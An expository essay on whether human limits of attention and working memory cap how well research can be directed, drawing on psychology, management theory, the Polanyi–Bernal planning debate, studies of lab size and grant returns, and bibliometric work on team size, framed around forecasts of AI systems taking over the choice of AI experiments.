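# Whether human cognitive limits set a ceiling on how well research can be directed

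## What directing research involves and what a ceiling would mean

Directing research means choosing problems, selecting and funding projects, interpreting results, stopping failing projects and coordinating the people who do the work. Everyone who does this has limited attention, memory, foresight and time to learn. The human-ceiling hypothesis is that these limits cap how well people can direct research, so that past some level more talent or experience stops helping. The question matters to anyone who funds or manages science, and it has recently become pressing for people who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence.

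AI companies have begun to hand AI research over to AI systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Judgment about what to do with the code has lagged. In *When AI builds itself*, an account of its own practice, Anthropic reports that its model Claude matches or exceeds skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is well behind them at choosing goals. If AI systems also take over the choice of experiments, the pace of progress will depend on how much better at it they can become than the best people. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, guess that they could become at least a thousand times better. A forecaster who thought that no mind could choose experiments much better than the best people already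 do would expect much slower progress.

### Direction and execution

The head of a laboratory might have 100 proposals, money for ten, and a year in which to decide which of the ten to stop. She began directing the research before the proposals arrived, when she wrote a call for proposals that steered applicants towards some problems and away from others. Next she has to choose ten. There are about 17 trillion possible sets, too many to compare, so she scores the proposals one at a time and perhaps notices that two duplicate each other. In March a project reports a two per cent improvement, and she has to judge whether that is a real effect or noise. By June two projects are behind schedule, and she has to work out which is just slow and which is mistaken. Throughout the year she passes findings between teams and decides who gets the microscope.

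The rest is execution, which means coding, building, running and recording experiments for research that somebody has already chosen. Fourie's *AI and the Research Team* divides an ordinary team in much the same way, with a principal investigator who sets direction and evaluates results.

The line between directing research and carrying it out blurs at small scales. A programmer who picks a setting for a test run is directing a very small experiment, and Kokotajlo and Lifland describe AI research as loops made of smaller loops. The two jobs can still be separated. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, gives them to two different systems. The Researcher describes experiments in words and never writes experiment code, and the Coder implements them. Before the Coder implements a description, a monitor checks that it leaves no research decisions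 to the Coder. In the paper's worked example, about choosing training text in nine languages, the description specifies each language's share, what to do if a language runs out of text, and which losses to report.

Anthropic's model Opus 4.8 seems to have done about as well under the split as when it designed and ran everything itself. The ratio of the two results was 1.05, but the 95% interval, 0.69 to 1.67, is wide enough that there could be a real difference.

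### Taste, experiment compute and software efficiency

Forecasters of AI fold much of directing into one quantity, research taste: skill at choosing problems and experiments and at drawing the right conclusions from results. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an online argument about how far such skill could rise, defines it by its effect, as how much a researcher learns per experiment on average. Taste then works as a multiplier. In the simplest version,

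research progress = research taste × number of experiments,

and a laboratory head who learns twice as much from each of ten grants does as well as an ordinary head with twenty. Jaffe and Sherburn measure it in hours of computing. If an expert needs 40 hours on a graphics processor to reach some score and an AI system reaches it in 20, they credit the system with twice the expert's taste. The hours are serial, one experiment after another on one chip, so that each can build on the last; running twenty experiments side by side gives no such chance.

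Taste is narrower than directing research because it excludes most of the work of coordinating people. *TasteVal* measures only part of taste, since it gives the Researcher a fixed problem.

Experiment compute is the computing power available for running AI experiments, as distinct from the final training of a model. It plays the same role as the laboratory head's money. In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch, one big training run takes most of a company's machines, and the research teams share what is left, each making one small training run a week. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about a scenario with 900 times as much cognitive labour. Its main finding was that experiment compute would probably still be a bottleneck. Taste matters so much in these forecasts because,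 once writing code takes almost no effort and experiments remain scarce, much of the remaining gain has to come from picking better experiments. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure taste in language models, likewise argues that a system that picks the right experiment gets more insight out of less compute.

Software efficiency, the last of the terms, is how much AI capability a given amount of training compute yields. Better algorithms and data raise it. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because researchers can use its gains almost at once, while new chips and buildings take years. A well-directed project produces more efficient software, which produces a more capable AI system, which may direct the next project better. How long this cycle can continue depends partly on how much research direction can improve.

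### Three ceilings

The individual ceiling is the best that one human mind can do at directing research. A research director who reads 100 proposals in two weeks has forgotten the details of the fifth by the eightieth, and she knows only one or two of the fields they cover well.

A research director can send chemistry questions to a chemist, average the scores of five reviewers, and put a deputy in charge of each small group of projects. The organisational ceiling is the best direction that people can give together through this kind of specialisation, pooling of judgments and delegation.

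The task ceiling, the best direction that any mind could give, is above both. It depends on how well anyone could predict research outcomes. Some proposals fail because of a fact about cells or metals that nobody could have inferred from what was known at the time.

A group can always defer to its best member, so the organisational ceiling is at least as high as the individual one, although organisations often do worse than their best member would alone. Neither ceiling can exceed the task ceiling. Headroom is the gap between the task ceiling and the best direction humans can provide, alone or together.

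Some invented numbers show why the ceiling is hard to see from the head's own record. Suppose her scores and the later values of the 100 projects follow bell curves, and call the correlation between the two her predictive validity. The ten proposals she ranks highest will then beat the pool's average by about 1.73 standard deviations times that correlation. With a correlation of 0.3, she gains 0.52 standard deviations. The headroom is another 0.17 if the best possible judge could reach 0.4, and more than one standard deviation if that judge could reach 0.9, but her record would be the same in either case.

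The task ceiling also depends on the information available. It is lower when there are only proposals to go on than when there are results. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated something close to this ceiling for forecasts of small machine-learning experiments. They ran 24 experiments nine times each with fresh random seeds, and the scores varied enough that even a forecaster who knew the true average result would miss by at least 0.21, in units of the usual change from one score to the next. A forecaster who repeats the previous score misses by 0.61. Chance therefore makes some error unavoidable, but foresight could still reduce the error a good deal. This limit applies to forecasting exact scores, though, and a director can often rank two experiments correctly without knowing either score.

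| Ceiling that binds | What happens in the laboratory | Prediction for an AI director |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, with the organisational ceiling close to the task ceiling | The head loses track; reviewers and deputies make up most of the loss | Beats any one person, but hardly beats a well-run institution |
| Organisational, with the task ceiling far above | Reviewers and deputies help up to a point, and foreseeable winners still go unfunded | Does much better than people, however they organise |
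| Task | No one could have told the best ten from the rest | Stops about where the best people stop, and gains only by being cheaper or faster |

Having much room to direct research better would not by itself make progress fast. In Jones (2025), AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. He uses these to derive what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. Even a perfect director, for example, would have to wait for cell cultures to grow. Chan and colleagues list similar frictions in AI research, including training runs that can take three months or more and discoveries that get harder as the easy ones run out. These frictions would slow research under any director, so slow research is poor evidence that the directors have reached a limit.

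### What would count as evidence

If a director's attention is the limit, output per person should fall as her load grows. A head with thirty projects would get less from each than a head with ten. But she would get less even with unlimited attention, because funding more projects means accepting weaker proposals. In the invented example, a perfect judge's choices average 1.73 standard deviations above the pool's mean when she funds ten and only 1.15 when she funds thirty. Teams also queue for the same equipment and duplicate each other's work. And some work cannot be divided among more people. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a robot factory whose improvement takes several rounds of finding a change, making it and testing it. Without something like an accurate simulator of the production line, extra staff cannot remove the time these successive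 steps take. The available tools set that ceiling, but a researcher who counted only output and headcount could easily mistake it for a limit of the manager.

Accuracy at selection is a more direct measure. If experienced judges pick winners no better than moderately experienced ones, they may have reached the limit of a human mind or learned everything that a proposal can reveal, and the plateau would look the same in both cases. Lack of practice could also produce it. *My research process*, an essay on learning to do research, observes that the speed of learning depends on feedback, and that feedback on taste comes very slowly, especially for large decisions such as choosing a project. Someone who sees how only a dozen big choices turned out in a career may stop improving because the career ends. The feedback is also incomplete, since the laboratory head finds out what became of her ten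 projects but almost never what the other ninety would have done.

If the best researchers were all near a common limit, their abilities should cluster just below it. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no such clustering, and *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* bases an argument on its absence. The very best researchers seem to be perhaps ten times as good as those at the 90th percentile, even though their brains, genes and experience are nearly the same. If such small differences matter that much, the far larger differences possible for designed minds should matter more.

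This is a fair argument against a shared limit just above today's best, but it is weaker evidence of how much room for improvement remains. The factor of ten is an impression, and results can differ tenfold between people of similar skill when early luck brings money and good colleagues, which lead to further results. A limit also doesn't have to produce bunching. Human height is limited, yet very tall people become steadily rarer as height increases, with no crowd at some maximum.

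The most informative result would be a machine beating the best people on real outcomes, since that would prove that the task ceiling, for that task, lies above those people. Agreement with human judges is not a substitute. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) scores AI systems on whether they share experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of proposals, so a system with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks where it rightly disagreed with them. *TasteVal* does score real outcomes, and one system has already passed its expert baseline. The significance of that result depends heavily on who the experts were and what they did. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people for eight tasks and took the best attempt at each, which is a small sample for estimating the best that humans can do. The tasks also ran on a single chip and gave quick, clean scores, which is true of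 few important research problems. If a machine failed to beat the experts, that would settle even less, because the cause could be either a poor machine or a low task ceiling.

Making two or more of these observations on the same decisions would be far more informative than making any of them separately. Suppose that lone experts, a panel and an AI system all ranked the laboratory's 100 proposals, and that the funder also funded a random sample of the rejected ones to learn how they turned out. If the panel beat the lone experts and the machine beat the panel, the machine's lead would be a lower bound on the possible improvement over that panel. If all three levelled off at the same accuracy, that would suggest the task set the limit, unless the machine had learned its judgment from people and inherited their blind spots.

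## How many people and projects one director can follow

The laboratory head has ten projects running, and a result in one often matters to another. How many she can think about together depends on working memory, the small store that keeps information active while people use it. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) reviewed the evidence and argued that this store holds about four items, with averages of three to five across many kinds of task. Psychologists had for decades put the number at about seven, after a 1956 paper by George Miller.

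Cowan measures the store in chunks, which are sets of concepts linked strongly to one another and weakly to whatever else the person has in mind. Someone trying to remember the letters fbicbsibmirs has twelve things to hold, or only four if she spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Experimenters see the limit clearly only when they prevent this grouping, for example by making people repeat a single word while they take in the list.

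Psychologists still disagree about how many units working memory can hold. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) compared two tests that tend to give different answers. In one, people glance at coloured squares and say whether a square has changed colour. In the other, they look at a figure and press a separate key for each feature they notice. The key-pressing test gave an estimate about one unit higher, perhaps because comparing the squares uses up a unit. Other estimates are as high as six or seven. The laboratory head's ten projects exceed all of these estimates.

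People who go over the limit may still remember individual things but lose the connections between them. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people lists of words and then asked for one word from the list. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but the wrong answers were nearly always other words from the same list. An overloaded research director might similarly remember that somebody's cell line was contaminated but blame the wrong project, although remembering a list for a few seconds is very different from following research for a year.

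### How many variables people can combine

Reasoning seems to have a related limit on how many things a person can consider in relation to each other. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process*, measured this limit with statistical interactions. In a two-way interaction, for example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, with a stronger preference for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. If icing the cakes changes how much stronger the preference is, the interaction is three-way, and nobody can work it out by looking at one variable at a time.

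The 30 participants were academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with such data. They looked at bar charts and had to choose the wording that correctly completed a description of each one. Harder problems also tend to involve more reading, so the researchers compared a three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had the same total number of bars. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. Participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions.

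Halford took this to suggest, in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information* (2005), that we would not be able to understand a five-dimensional world. But mathematicians work in five dimensions, and statisticians fit five-way interactions, because they don't try to see everything at once. The experiment, by contrast, deliberately used problems that people could not easily break into parts.

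People can simplify most problems by splitting them into steps and taking those in order, or by combining several variables into one. For example, velocity relates distance to time, but a driver reads it off a dial as a single number. *Planning Following Stroke* points out that the driver temporarily loses the relationship between distance and time. The dial doesn't show how the speed would change if the same trip took longer.

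The laboratory head has aids of the same kind. Her notebook holds the details of her other projects, so she only has to keep in mind the ones she is comparing. Software can estimate how five variables interact. Expertise lets her think in larger chunks, so she recognizes one contaminated culture where a student sees a dozen odd readings. William Chase and Herbert Simon found something similar in chess in 1973. Strong players could rebuild a position from a real game after a brief look, but they lost most of their advantage when the pieces were placed at random. These aids have the same drawback as the driver's dial. A green light on her spreadsheet doesn't show her which of a project's assumptions another team has just disproved.

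Simon built a general theory on limits like these and called it bounded rationality. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) and later papers, he argued that people in organisations cannot list every option, foresee the consequences of each and pick the best, as a perfectly rational chooser would. Instead they search until they find an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Given a way to score each set, a computer could get through the laboratory head's 17 trillion possible sets of ten proposals. With 1,000 proposals there would be more than 10^23 sets, and the computer would have to take shortcuts too. Bounded rationality is therefore a good reason to expect human direction to fall short of the best possible, but it gives no estimate of how far short.

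### Counting relationships

Management writers tried to turn the limits of attention into a rule about span of control, the number of people or projects that one manager directly oversees. Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general, wrote in 1921 that the average brain can effectively handle three to six others. He also described a politician at Munitions who gave seventeen deputies direct access and nearly died of overwork. In 1933 V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant, supplied a formula, which *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick and Urwick, 1937) reprinted.

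Graicunas starts with a manager called Tom, who has two subordinates, Dick and Harry. Tom can deal with each of them alone, which makes two relationships. He can also deal with Dick while Harry is there, or with Harry while Dick is there, and Graicunas counts these separately because people behave differently in company. Finally, Dick has an opinion of Harry and Harry has one of Dick, and Tom has to bear both in mind when they work together. That makes six. With n subordinates there are n direct relationships, n(n − 1) cross relationships between subordinates, and n(2^(n−1) − 1) group relationships, which count every group of two or more once for each of its members. The total is

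n(2^(n−1) + n − 1).

A fifth subordinate more than doubles the number of relationships, from 44 to 100 (5 + 20 + 75), and a sixth raises it to 222. Graicunas concluded that a manager of non-routine work should have at most five subordinates, and most probably only four.

To reach that conclusion from his formula, Graicunas assumes that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the numbers in his table for four subordinates. He offers no measurement to support either figure. He also argues from the fact that most people can repeat back only about six digits, but a manager doesn't have to hold her whole staff in mind at once, and she can write things down.

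A more common objection is that Graicunas counts every possible relationship, when a manager has to attend only to those that cause work. His formula gives the politician with seventeen deputies more than 1.1 million relationships to look after, because it counts every possible group of deputies, and most of those groups can never have met. Graicunas's lower count, which includes each pair and each group only once, still gives 41 relationships for five subordinates and 78 for six, and it nearly doubles with each further person.

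For the laboratory head, the full formula gives 5,210 relationships among ten projects. But there are only 45 pairs of projects, and if two projects share a microscope and three others use the same cell line, just four of those pairs need her attention. As long as each new project affects only a few others, her load grows roughly in proportion to the number of projects. Graicunas partly concedes this when he notes that a British divisional general in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but that three of them commanded infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. Similarly, a funder of unrelated grants can follow many more projects than someone whose teams all build parts of one machine.

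A small span also has a drawback. Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, compared the accepted principles of management to proverbs, which tend to come in contradictory pairs. Advice to keep spans small conflicts with advice to keep the number of levels small. If every manager oversees five people, 625 researchers need 156 managers in four layers. If every manager oversees 25, they need only 26 managers in two layers, and reports from researchers pass through fewer people before reaching the top. Graicunas's formula leaves out this drawback of small spans, so it could not identify the best span even if its count were right.

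### Polanyi, Bernal and the planning of science

A government that plans science has to follow far more people and projects than any manager, and in the 1930s and 1940s British scientists argued over whether anyone could do it. J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and a Marxist, made the case for planning in *The Social Function of Science* (1939). He thought British science was short of money and wasted much of what it had, with laboratories duplicating each other's work and useful results getting lost among too many journals. Bernal wanted scientists to plan their research together and share findings through a central service. He accepted that discoveries would upset any plan, so he wanted plans to be flexible.

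The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that central planning of science was impossible. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he imagines a team that must finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. If each helper takes away a share of the pieces, few of them will fit together. If each gets a copy of the whole puzzle, the team does little better than one good solver. The helpers go much faster at a single table, where each can see what the others have just placed and look for the piece that now fits. Scientists do this by reading each other's results. Polanyi argues that if one person takes charge, the helpers stop acting on their own initiative and the whole group becomes only as effective as that person.

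Polanyi put numbers on the limits of central direction in a 1948 article about planned economies. He wrote that an economy with n productive units needs n times as many adjustments as a central authority could make in the same time. In his example, which Bladel quotes in *Against Polanyi-Centrism*, an economy of 100,000 firms under a single authority would adjust at about 1/100,000 of its usual rate. The calculation assumes that the authority takes as long over one adjustment as a firm does, and that it has to make every adjustment itself.

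Most research directors leave the detailed work to their teams. A laboratory head might choose ten problems, let the teams work on them, and step in when two teams need the same microscope. Polanyi's account of science also requires someone to make such choices, because he wants grants to go to the most promising scientists and subjects. He relies on scientific opinion to guide those choices. Each scientist can judge only a small part of science, but that part includes some neighbouring work, so a chain of overlapping judgments runs from astronomy to medicine. Polanyi therefore accepts that individuals have a ceiling but thinks that scientists together can far exceed it, provided that none of them is in charge.

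Polanyi's evidence that a central authority cannot effectively improve on the spontaneous growth of science comes largely from one episode. In 1945 the University Grants Committee asked the Royal Society to help identify neglected subjects, and committees of leading scientists drew up lists. Polanyi helped compile the one for chemistry and thought it vague and trivial. A year later the Society sent universities a letter that singled out seven recommendations for new schools of research, with almost no effect. Polanyi thought this proved his claim, but the committees could only advise, and he had told his chairman that he would not support the chemistry recommendations at his own university. The episode is reasonable evidence that eminent scientists struggle to produce a useful list of neglected subjects. It doesn't show whether a planner with a budget and a permanent staff would have done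 better or worse.

Polanyi is more convincing on foresight. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme what technical uses relativity might have. Neither could think of any, and the first atomic bomb exploded within months. Nobody in 1905 could have funded Einstein for the sake of nuclear energy. Even a planner with a perfect memory would have had this problem, because the limit lies in the task. But Polanyi's argument is much weaker once people know what they are trying to build. After physicists learned about fission, a government programme under close central direction built the bomb. Polanyi explicitly excludes government and industrial laboratories from his argument. As Fehér explains, he drew a sharp line between pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, and applied science, which serves practical ends.

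Soviet industry plainly ran at more than 1/100,000 of the normal rate, which might have served as a test of Polanyi's limit. But on Bladel's account, Polanyi would not call the Soviet economy socialist, because it existed and he held that a socialist economy was impossible. He also credited all Soviet scientific progress to original scientists choosing their own problems. If every success of a planned system counts as unplanned, no evidence can show where the limit lies.

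The Soviet record is stronger evidence against Bernal's flexible plans. Polanyi recalls that the state stopped research in genetics for twenty-five years. A central authority can stop work everywhere it rules, whereas a university department that makes the same mistake loses the work to its rivals. The state acted for political reasons, not because its planners were overloaded, but Bernal's plans depended on planners noticing and admitting their mistakes.

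Bernal's case for planning science is strongest for a few large decisions, such as how much money science receives and how results circulate. Polanyi's objections are strongest for the thousands of small choices that depend on what a researcher has just seen in the lab. A planner with far more capacity than any human to follow research could make some of those small choices, but only if the researchers had recorded what they saw.

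### Coordination as the scarce factor in firms

Economists met the same problem when they asked why firms don't grow forever. A firm that doubles its machines and workers should be able to double its output at the same unit cost, unless something stays fixed. Nicholas Kaldor, in *The Equilibrium of the Firm* (1934), suggested that the fixed factor was the ability to coordinate. A firm can hire more supervisors, because each one can watch a separate group. But somebody has to weigh every part of the business against every other, and Kaldor thought a single mind had to do this. He also saw that coordination takes effort only while circumstances are changing, so the limit would vanish in a completely settled economy. Research never settles, because each new result can change which project deserves the money. A research director would therefore always face Kaldor's limit.

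Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that management limits how fast a firm can grow, not how large it can become. New managers have to learn how the firm works and how to work with their colleagues. They learn this from existing managers, who have less time for other work while teaching them. Suppose a laboratory has six experienced project leaders and each can train one newcomer in two years. It can have 12 leaders in two years and 24 in four, but it cannot have 24 next year, however much it pays.

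Robert Lucas, in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (1978), made the span depend on talent. In a simplified version of his model, a manager of talent x with n workers produces

output = x × n^a,

where a lies between 0 and 1, so that each extra worker adds less than the one before. If every worker costs w, the most profitable team has (ax/w)^(1/(1−a)) members. With a = 0.8, a manager with 10 per cent more talent should run a team 61 per cent larger, and her output will also be 61 per cent larger.

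Small differences in talent can therefore look much larger than they are. With the same value of a, a manager needs only 58 per cent more talent to produce ten times as much. This could partly explain the apparent tenfold lead of the very best researchers, if observers judge them by what their teams produce. However, Lucas's model assumes that each extra worker adds less, so it cannot show that limited attention is the cause.

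In practice, spans vary and change over time. In the early 1920s, according to a remark that Graicunas quotes, the president of General Electric had eight or nine direct reports and was reorganising to get down to four or five. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf, in *The Flattening Firm* (2006), followed several hundred large American companies from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. The number of managers who reported directly to the chief executive rose by more than half, which took the typical company past Graicunas's maximum of five. Human brains did not change in that time, so the earlier, smaller span cannot have been the most that people could manage. The chief executives may have had better information, or they may have looked less closely at each manager's work, but the number of direct reports is not enough to tell which.

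A much larger figure, about 150, often appears as the number of people with whom a person can keep up stable relationships. Robin Dunbar estimated it in the early 1990s by taking the relationship between group size and the relative size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, in other primates and extending it to humans. Patrik Lindenfors, Andreas Wartel and Johan Lind, in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed* (2021), repeated the exercise with several data sets and statistical methods. Their estimates differed widely, with 95 per cent intervals running from a handful of people to several hundred, and they concluded that this method cannot yield a specific number. Even a precise figure would be of little use here, because someone who can keep up with 150 acquaintances cannot necessarily judge 150 experiments.

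### Load and the quality of decisions

A limit on how many projects one person can follow need not limit how well research can be directed. A laboratory head with 40 hours a week for her projects can give ten projects four hours each, or thirty projects 80 minutes each. If it takes four hours to examine a project properly, she will judge thirty projects badly. But if the funder appointed two more equally good heads, all thirty could get proper attention, and only the connections between projects under different heads would be lost. So when output per project falls as a laboratory grows, the fall may reflect how little time the head has for each project, and may be weak evidence of how well she could direct research with enough time.

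Adding people doesn't help when a decision is too complicated for any of them. In a 1998 University of Queensland report, Halford explained that people who have difficulty with such decisions often know everything they need to know, but have to combine too much of it at once. In a later report from the university, he warned that an overloaded worker may give up or, more seriously, may switch to a simplified version of the task and get it wrong. If five variables matter jointly, three people who can each handle four may all leave something out.

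Scientific method is partly a way around this problem. Suppose a result won't repeat because of some combination of the reagent, the temperature, the age of the cells, the instrument and the technician. The laboratory head can try two options for each, run all 32 combinations and use software to find the interaction, without having to picture all five factors together. The extra experiments make up for the limits of her working memory. Someone who could guess the right combination from what was already known might need only two or three.

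A larger working memory would help a director most in guessing which combinations of factors to test. Software can check an interaction that somebody has thought of, but 20 possible factors contain 15,504 sets of five, and few laboratories could test more than a tiny fraction of them. Nobody knows how much better the director's guesses would be. Halford's experiment measured whether people could match a description to an interaction on a chart, but did not test whether people who can hold more variables in mind choose better experiments. If most important effects depend on only two or three variables, the extra capacity would rarely matter.

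## How research output changes as laboratories and teams grow

If a director's attention is scarce, a laboratory that doubles in size should less than double its output. Researchers who study this usually fit the equation

output = a × size^b,

where a is a constant and b is the percentage rise in output that goes with a one per cent rise in size. Economists call b an elasticity. When b is 1, output keeps pace with size. When b is 0.7, a laboratory twice as large produces only 1.62 times as much. Splitting one laboratory into two equal ones would then raise total output by 2^0.3, or about 23 per cent.

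The 23 per cent gain depends on finding a second laboratory head as good as the first. With b at 0.7, the split lowers total output if the second laboratory produces less than about 62 per cent of what the first does at the same size.

### Laboratories and their heads

For *Research groups* (2015), Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker asked heads of British biology laboratories how many people worked for them, and counted the papers each head had published in the previous five years. The 398 groups averaged 7.3 members, including the head, and 22 papers. The number of papers grew as group size to the power 0.57. If that relationship held after a laboratory was split into two equal groups, their combined output would be 35 per cent higher. Papers from larger groups also drew slightly more citations each, with an exponent of 0.12, which suggests that a group's total citations grow roughly as its size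 to the power 0.7. However, size explained less than a fifth of the variation in papers, so it was a poor guide to any particular group's output.

Cook and colleagues saw two possible reasons for the low exponent. Large groups might waste effort, or the head might simply produce more than anyone else, so that her contribution is spread more thinly as the group grows. To find out, they fitted a straight line to the raw numbers:

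papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × members other than the head.

A curve did not fit the data significantly better than a straight line. On this evidence, the fifteenth member adds as many papers as the second, and large groups are no less efficient. A head with nine staff would produce 27.2 papers, while two heads with four staff each would produce 35.4. The difference of 8.2 papers comes from replacing one junior member, who adds 1.9 papers, with a second head, who adds 10.1, and not from stretched attention in the larger group.

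Cook and colleagues' study is the closest the literature has to a test of the leader's attention, but it has weaknesses. They recorded each group's size on a single day and compared it with five years of papers. Because groups grow and shrink, the recorded sizes contain errors, which flatten the fitted line and raise its intercept, making the head look more productive than she is. Most of the groups also had fewer than ten members, so few heads had heavy loads. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the head's own contribution might fall as her group grows.

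Output also depends on what kind of researchers join. Each postdoctoral researcher added about 3.5 papers in five years, and each doctoral student about 1.5. Annamaria Conti and Christopher Liu found similar differences in *Bringing the Lab Back In* (2015), a study of MIT's biology department from 1966 to 2000. Researchers with their own fellowships tended to contribute more. If growing laboratories add mostly students, output per person will fall however closely the head supervises them.

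### Grants

Studies of grants ask the funder's version of the question. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, took 374 Canadian researchers who received grants from the country's main science funder in 2002, and related four years of funding to four measures of output. They found these exponents:

| Output measure | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
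| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Citations to those papers | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations to the most-cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of very highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

The British and Canadian studies support exponents of about 0.4 to 0.8 for papers and about 0.7 to 1.1 for total citations. None of the three Canadian citation exponents differs significantly from 1. A funder who cares about citations therefore has much weaker grounds for splitting grants than one who counts papers. Funding also explained at most 28 per cent of the differences between researchers.

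Fortin and Currie then tracked individual researchers as their funding changed. Those whose grants grew between 2002–2005 and 2006–2009 did not, on average, increase their output. Output in the earlier period was the best predictor of output in the later one.

In the United States the argument has centred on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the country's academic biomedical research. In 2010 Jeremy Berg, who directed one of its institutes, reported that the number of papers a laboratory published and the standing of the journals they appeared in rose with its funding up to about $750,000 a year and then declined. Cook and colleagues point out that he gave no statistical evidence for the decline. Jon Lorsch, Berg's successor, argued in 2015 that the institute should spread its money over more laboratories. In *Decreasing Marginal Returns and NIH Grant Support*,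 Lauer et al. (2017) agreed how many points each type of grant was worth before looking at any results, to try to avoid an obvious source of bias. They measured output with a citation score that adjusts for a paper's field and age.

In 2017 the NIH drew on internal analyses to announce a limit equivalent to three of its standard grants per researcher. Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* reports that leading scientists and universities were outraged, and that the agency dropped the plan within about a month. The agency returned to the idea in June 2026 with NIH's *Request for Information* (2026), on a proposal to cap how many grants one investigator can lead at once. UCSF's *NIH Seeks Input on Proposed Cap for Research Project Grants per Investigator* (2026) gives the agency's estimates that a cap of two, three or four grants could free between $1.3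 billion and $3.5 billion for some 1,900 to 5,200 more investigators. The NIH suggests that lab heads may be unable to oversee teams that become too large and complex, which is a version of the human-ceiling hypothesis. It also cites a preprint that found markedly lower returns beyond about three standard grants, according to R&D World's *NIH proposes grant cap that could help some labs and strain others*, but the preprint offers large, inefficient teams only as a possible explanation.

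The Good Science Project objects that these studies are correlational and count papers and citations rather than the discoveries and cures the NIH wants. It proposes that the agency randomly assign applications to two tracks, one of which favours new investigators and people with a single grant. That would be a much better test of the cap, but it still wouldn't show whether attention caused any difference, because the two tracks would also fund different people.

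Studies disagree on whether research shows diminishing returns to size. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* found diminishing returns to funding, in both papers and scientific impact, among 12,720 researchers in Quebec. But a study of Norwegian microbiology, reviewed in *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, found no relationship between group size and productivity. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* compares the overall conclusions of 42 studies. Fifteen found increasing returns to size, nine found diminishing returns, and the others found constant returns, a peak, or nothing clear.

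Returns to size seem to depend on the level at which researchers measured it. Of the 13 studies of whole universities and institutes, nine found increasing returns. Of the 18 studies of individual investigators and research teams, four found increasing returns and five found diminishing ones. This pattern is consistent with a limit in the individual leader, since a university can grow by adding laboratories, each with its own head. It could also arise if universities save money by sharing libraries and expensive instruments.

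### Small teams and disruption

Paper counts miss whether a team opened a new line of work or extended an old one. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, which became a much-cited *Nature* article in 2019, tried to capture the difference with the disruption index. The idea is that after a disruptive paper appears, later authors cite it and stop citing the work it built on. The index sorts later papers into F, which cite the paper but none of its references, B, which cite both, and R, which cite only the references. Then

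disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

A score of 1 means that the paper has completely displaced its predecessors, and −1 means that everyone cites it alongside them.

Wu and colleagues calculated the disruption index for tens of millions of papers, as well as for patents and software projects, and found that it fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 per cent for citations, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the top 5 per cent for disruption. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work. Nearly two thirds of the decline in disruption remained when they compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject matter.

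Critics soon argued that the index depends too much on how many references a paper lists. Suppose ten later papers cite an article, four of them along with one of its references, and ten more cite only the references. The score is (6 − 4)/20, or 0.1. If the article had listed more references, two of the other six papers might also have cited one of those, and 30 papers might have cited only the references. The same article would then score (4 − 6)/40, or −0.05. Larger teams tend to list more references, and both teams and reference lists have grown over the decades. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen and colleagues (2024) adjusted for such trends and found that disruption rose slightly with team size. The difference between teams of two and teams of 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations.

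Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to settle the matter by running all 320 combinations of the disputed choices on the same 108,322 papers. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 of the analyses and significantly more disruptive in 38. They then discarded the analyses they thought hard to defend, such as those that didn't compare authors with themselves. Smaller teams were more disruptive in 58 of the remaining 60, and larger teams were significantly more disruptive in none. But the average effect was tiny. Going from two authors to seven lowered disruption by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation, while the gap between the median author and one at the 90th percentile was 30 per cent of a standard deviation.

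The dispute resumed in October 2026 with Huang and Xie's *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were about as long as those of solo authors. Larger teams then scored higher, reversing the earlier pattern. Huang and Xie also proposed a new measure, which scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the results. On this measure, disruption rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. Given one Nobel-winning paper and one ordinary paper, the new measure ranks the Nobel paper higher about 98 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the old index.

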